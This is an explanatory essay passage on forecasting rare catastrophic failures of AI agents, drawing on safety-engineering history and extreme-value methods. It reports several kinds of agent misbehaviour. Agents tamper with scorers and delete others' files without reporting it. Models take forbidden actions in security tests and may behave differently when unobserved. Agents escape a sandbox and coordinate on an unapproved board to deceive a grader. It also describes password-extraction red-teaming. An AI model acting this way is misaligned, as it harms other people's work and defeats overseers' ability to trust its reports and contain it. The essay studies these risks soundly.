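Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tasks without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the rate in the example. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes 300,000 tasks without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe during the test raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n.

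Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chat model that would wrongly comply with a harmful request on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of missing the problem, but the model would fail this way about 100 times in ten billion uses.

If a catastrophe is as bad as a million hand-overs, relying on the system makes sense for a buyer only if the catastrophe rate on unflagged tasks is below one in a million. Showing that takes three million unflagged tasks without a catastrophe. At the per-problem price of running SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, this test would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million, and the buyer would have to repeat it after every update.

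Aviation has an even stricter target. Rabanser and colleagues note that American regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that aircraft meet this target would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Aircraft makers instead analyse each component and add backups, so that a crash requires several faults at once. If two parts each fail once in 32,000 hours and their faults are unrelated, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

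It is hard to make software backups fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students working separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated. A second AI system that checks the first may be a poor backup for the same reason.

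Testing whether a predictor catches catastrophes is even harder, because the tester needs many catastrophes to test it on. At 95% confidence, a predictor that flagged all ten catastrophes in a test could still miss up to 26% of future ones. To show at the same confidence that it catches at least 95%, it would have to catch 59 in a row. If one task in 100,000 ends in catastrophe, finding 59 would take about six million tasks.

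In the original example of 1,000 tasks, with ordinary failures at 5h each, the accurate system's total is 500h and the predictable system's is 280h. Suppose either system also causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 tasks, and each catastrophe is as bad as a million hand-overs, or a million hours. This adds an expected 10,000h to the accurate system's total, bringing it to 10,500h. If the predictor's flags are unrelated to catastrophes, its 230 flags still catch 23% of them by chance, so the predictable system's total rises by only 7,700h, to 7,980h. People would take 1,000h to do all the work, so they are the best choice if they don't cause such catastrophes themselves.

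A modest difference in catastrophe rates would reverse the ranking of the two systems. If the accurate system's rate were 30% lower, its total harm would be 7,500h, less than the other system's. A buyer would need to run about 15 million tasks on each system to have a good chance of detecting that difference. So when catastrophes account for most of the harm, ordinary test results are a poor reason to choose either system, unless small and large failures have the same causes.

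### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Safety engineers have argued about how minor accidents relate to serious ones since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent serious ones in the same proportion. If AI failures worked this way, a system with half as many ordinary failures would have half as many catastrophes, and a predictor that caught 95% of ordinary failures would catch about 95% of catastrophes.

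The ratio has had many critics. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, could not find the records behind it, and pointed to American insurance data in which small injury claims fell much faster than expensive ones. Andrew Hale, a safety researcher at Delft, argued in 2002 that minor and major accidents of the same type can share causes, but that this doesn't hold when people lump different types together; fewer paper cuts in an office, for example, don't mean a lower risk of fire.

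BP made a mistake of this kind at its refineries. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at the company's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, causing an explosion that killed 15 people and injured about 180. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, reported in 2007 that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge how well its American refineries were preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks, and had taken improving rates as a sign that these larger risks were under control. But injury rates mostly reflect events such as slips and falls, which a company can reduce without repairing faulty level gauges.

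The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation of the Texas City explosion found that the same vent stack had released flammable material several times in earlier years. Those releases were better warnings of an explosion than minor injuries such as sprained ankles.

Reports of misbehaving AI agents follow a pattern like Heinrich's, in which less severe incidents are more common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about such agents from public posts. For each severe incident, there are about five significant, 11 minor and 12 negligible ones. These ratios don't show that preventing the negligible incidents would prevent the severe ones. Nobody verified the reports, a language model sorted them into categories, and people are probably more likely to post about a lost database than about a badly named file.

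### Forecasting the worst case directly

The best reply to the objection is to measure near misses of the catastrophe itself. This is easier with a language model than with a refinery, because a developer can calculate how close each input came to causing a failure even when nothing went wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) turns these near misses into a forecast in four steps.

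1. Choose a harmful behaviour and estimate, for each test input, the probability p that the model's reply will show it. This may be as low as one in a million, so a test with one reply per input would nearly always look clean.
2. Convert each probability into a risk score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the tenth-highest score represents one input in 100 and the highest represents one in 1,000.
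4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to one input in 100,000, or however many inputs the model will receive in use.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. The highest values of many random quantities follow one of three standard patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel pattern, is a straight line on this plot.

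Suppose, for example, that the line puts p at 10⁻⁶ for one input in 100 and at 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The forecast p is then about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for one input in 10,000, about 1.7% for one in 100,000, and 16% for one in ten million. The developer can make this forecast from 1,000 inputs, hardly any of which had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a failure.

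Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using requests for dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 inputs to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. The forecast for the riskiest input was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72% of cases, and too low in 34%. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

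A simpler method, tested for comparison, fit a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases. This supports part of the objection, because typical inputs were a misleading guide to extreme ones. But the most extreme inputs in the test were a better guide, which supports the reply.

The team also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to gain power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, those where no test input had made the harmful choice more likely than not.

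Low probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 inputs has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single input looks dangerous. The same method can forecast this total risk.

A worst-case forecast estimates how risky the worst input will be but doesn't identify that input, so users can't rely on it to choose which task to hand over, as they could with the task-by-task predictions in the trade. It can help a developer decide whether to release a model. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the risk scores while the model is in use, which would show whether the model was getting closer to a failure.

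Testers can also search for dangerous inputs instead of waiting for them. If they make such inputs 1,000 times as common as in normal use, a one-in-100,000 catastrophe appears about 100 times in 10,000 tests, and they can then correct for the extra sampling. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous. The search can miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for.

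### Inputs of an unseen kind

The forecast assumes that test and real inputs come from the same source and that the test includes the riskiest kinds of input. Schwarzer and Niekum built an experiment in which the second assumption usually fails. They gave a language model a password, told it never to reveal it, and tested it with prompts designed to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text that a program had optimised to break the model. A test of 44 prompts usually included none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually included at least one.

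A line through the ten highest scores in such a test describes only the ordinary attempts. In mathematical form, the rare-catastrophe objection is that if those scores carry little information about the optimised prompts, no forecasting method based only on ordinary attempts can predict the result, however sophisticated it is.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into parts:

forecast − true worst score ≈ noise + curvature − effect of the missing kind.

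The noise depends on which inputs happened to be in the test, and with the usual settings it tends to make the forecast too high. Curvature, where the extreme scores don't follow a straight line, can make the forecast too high or too low. Leaving a risky kind of input out of the test always lowers the forecast. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), a conference paper on the same approach, describes the upward bias from noise as favourable to safety. That bias may explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. But a developer can't count on it, because a missing kind of input can lower the forecast by more than the noise raises it.

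Results on real prompts were worse than that 34%. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They based the risk score on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven, in one of the worse cases by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set.

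A larger test helps only if it includes the kind of input that was missing. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sources of inputs can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. A firm that tests a model on last year's customer requests can't assume that this year's most dangerous request will resemble any of them.

### Training for worst cases that can be forecast

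Schwarzer and Niekum change the model rather than the forecaster, because a better forecaster can't recover information that isn't in the test. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest scores in the deployment set from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. This extends work by Deshmukh and colleagues, who also trained systems to suit an evaluator but dealt with average scores.

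Training can reduce the forecast's error by making the model worse. If the forecast is too low, raising the risk on the test inputs moves the forecast closer to the true value. In one trial without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore uses only corrections that would lower an input's risk.

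With that safeguard, training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error about eight times smaller. Training the model directly to keep the password secret and correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the model each cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. The trained model's predictions on ordinary prompts also changed less than with direct training.

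In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without falling into traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts had many traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from just training the agent to earn higher rewards. After a simple correction to both sets of forecasts, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively. The agent's average reward rose by 27%, so better forecasts didn't make it worse at its main task.

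Part of the password result is less impressive than it looks, because training lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and a developer hardly needs an accurate forecast of a risk that small. A gentler version of the training, designed to change the model as little as possible, better tests whether predictability can improve on its own. This version cut the forecasts' squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets.

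In the first attempts on those toxic prompts, both the new method and direct risk training left the models unable to give normal replies, because the constraint meant to preserve their behaviour applied at the wrong point in the text. Moving the constraint fixed the problem in the gentler version. Schwarzer and Niekum also checked whether a model had just learned to reveal the password later in its reply, in text the risk score didn't cover. In 8,064 longer replies, the original model leaked the password 388 times and the trained model never did.

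The largest models in the training experiments had 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were synthetic. The test inputs were new but of the same kinds as the training inputs. A developer therefore needs examples of the rare kind, or at least a source that produces them, so the method can't protect against a kind of catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

This is advocates' best evidence that developers can make some worst cases predictable. But it doesn't support giving up accuracy, because the owner of the more accurate system could use the same method.

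### Guessing and cheating

Different faults in the same model don't always occur together. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent may tamper with the program that scores its work, or reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

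GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models, but it guesses on 59% of the factual questions it can't answer correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and guesses on 50% of such questions. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, and two of them, Carbon and Argon, guess on 11% and 4%. Among these three developers, those whose models cheated less had models that guess more.

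This is weak evidence that a model can rank well on one kind of fault and poorly on the other. Three developers are too few to establish a pattern, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order changes again on a test in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads, where Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest. Neither guessing nor this sort of cheating is a catastrophe. But a buyer who chose a model for its low guessing rate would have no grounds for expecting it to leave other people's files alone.

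Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios, which is also too few to rule out rare misconduct. Even if a model cheated in none of them, it could still cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios. Running each scenario more often would narrow the estimate for those 25 but wouldn't reveal what the model does in a new one.

### Deliberate misbehaviour

Ordinary errors tend to happen because a task is too hard or by chance. An agent that breaks a rule on purpose may be able to do the task honestly, so the task's difficulty may be a poor predictor of when the agent will break a rule.

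The UK AI Security Institute looked for such behaviour in its cybersecurity tests, counting a model as cheating if it left the permitted scope or took an explicitly forbidden action. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models did so. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models said the cheating was wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about a forbidden action and then carrying it out.

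These cases weaken several tools that work for ordinary errors. If an agent cheats and gets the right result, the test records a success. If 50 of a test's 900 successes came from cheating, a predictor trained on those results will learn to rate tasks where agents tend to cheat as safe. Asking the agent how confident it is won't help much either, since it may correctly expect its shortcut to work. AISI used another language model to read the agents' reasoning and actions, and treats the rates it found as lower limits because that monitor may miss some cases.

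The rule of three also fails if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is not being tested. In that case, a million tests without a failure put no limit on how often it will misbehave in real use. Extrapolating from a line through the ten highest risk scores has the same weakness, because all ten come from the test.

On the other hand, minor and serious cheating may share causes. Faisal describes research by Anthropic in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* similarly found that training a model to cheat on low-stakes tasks made it cheat much more on tasks with serious consequences. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the same view of Gray Swan's results.

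An incident in July 2026 fits this view. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with the ordinary aim of getting a better score. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to deceive the scoring program.

So a low rate of minor cheating is probably better evidence about serious cheating than a low rate of factual errors is. This matches Hale's argument that accidents share causes within a type. The training experiments show that cheating can spread once a model has learned it, but they don't show how many serious incidents to expect from a model that cheats in 4% of minor tasks.

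According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the harm could grow as models improve, even if they cheat no more often, because a more capable model may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. If the cheating rate stays at 1% but each case does ten times as much harm, total harm rises tenfold. This is a reason to give dangerous work to a less capable system, which could do less damage, but its failures may be no easier to predict.

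### Reducing the cost instead of predicting the failure

A buyer who can't predict a catastrophe may still be able to reduce the harm it does. Suppose a firm has run 300,000 clean tests, which put the catastrophe rate below one in 100,000. That is enough to justify relying on the system if a catastrophe is less than 100,000 times as bad as a hand-over, but not if it is a million times as bad. In that case, the firm could run another 2.7 million tests, or it could keep backups that the agent has no permission to change, so that a wrongly deleted archive means losing a day's work instead of the business. If the backups make a catastrophe only 10,000 times as bad as a hand-over, the existing tests are more than enough.

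This works whether the agent deletes the archive by mistake or on purpose, and the firm doesn't need to list the inputs that might cause the deletion. The limits can fail, as they did in July, so the firm also needs to test whether an agent can get around them.
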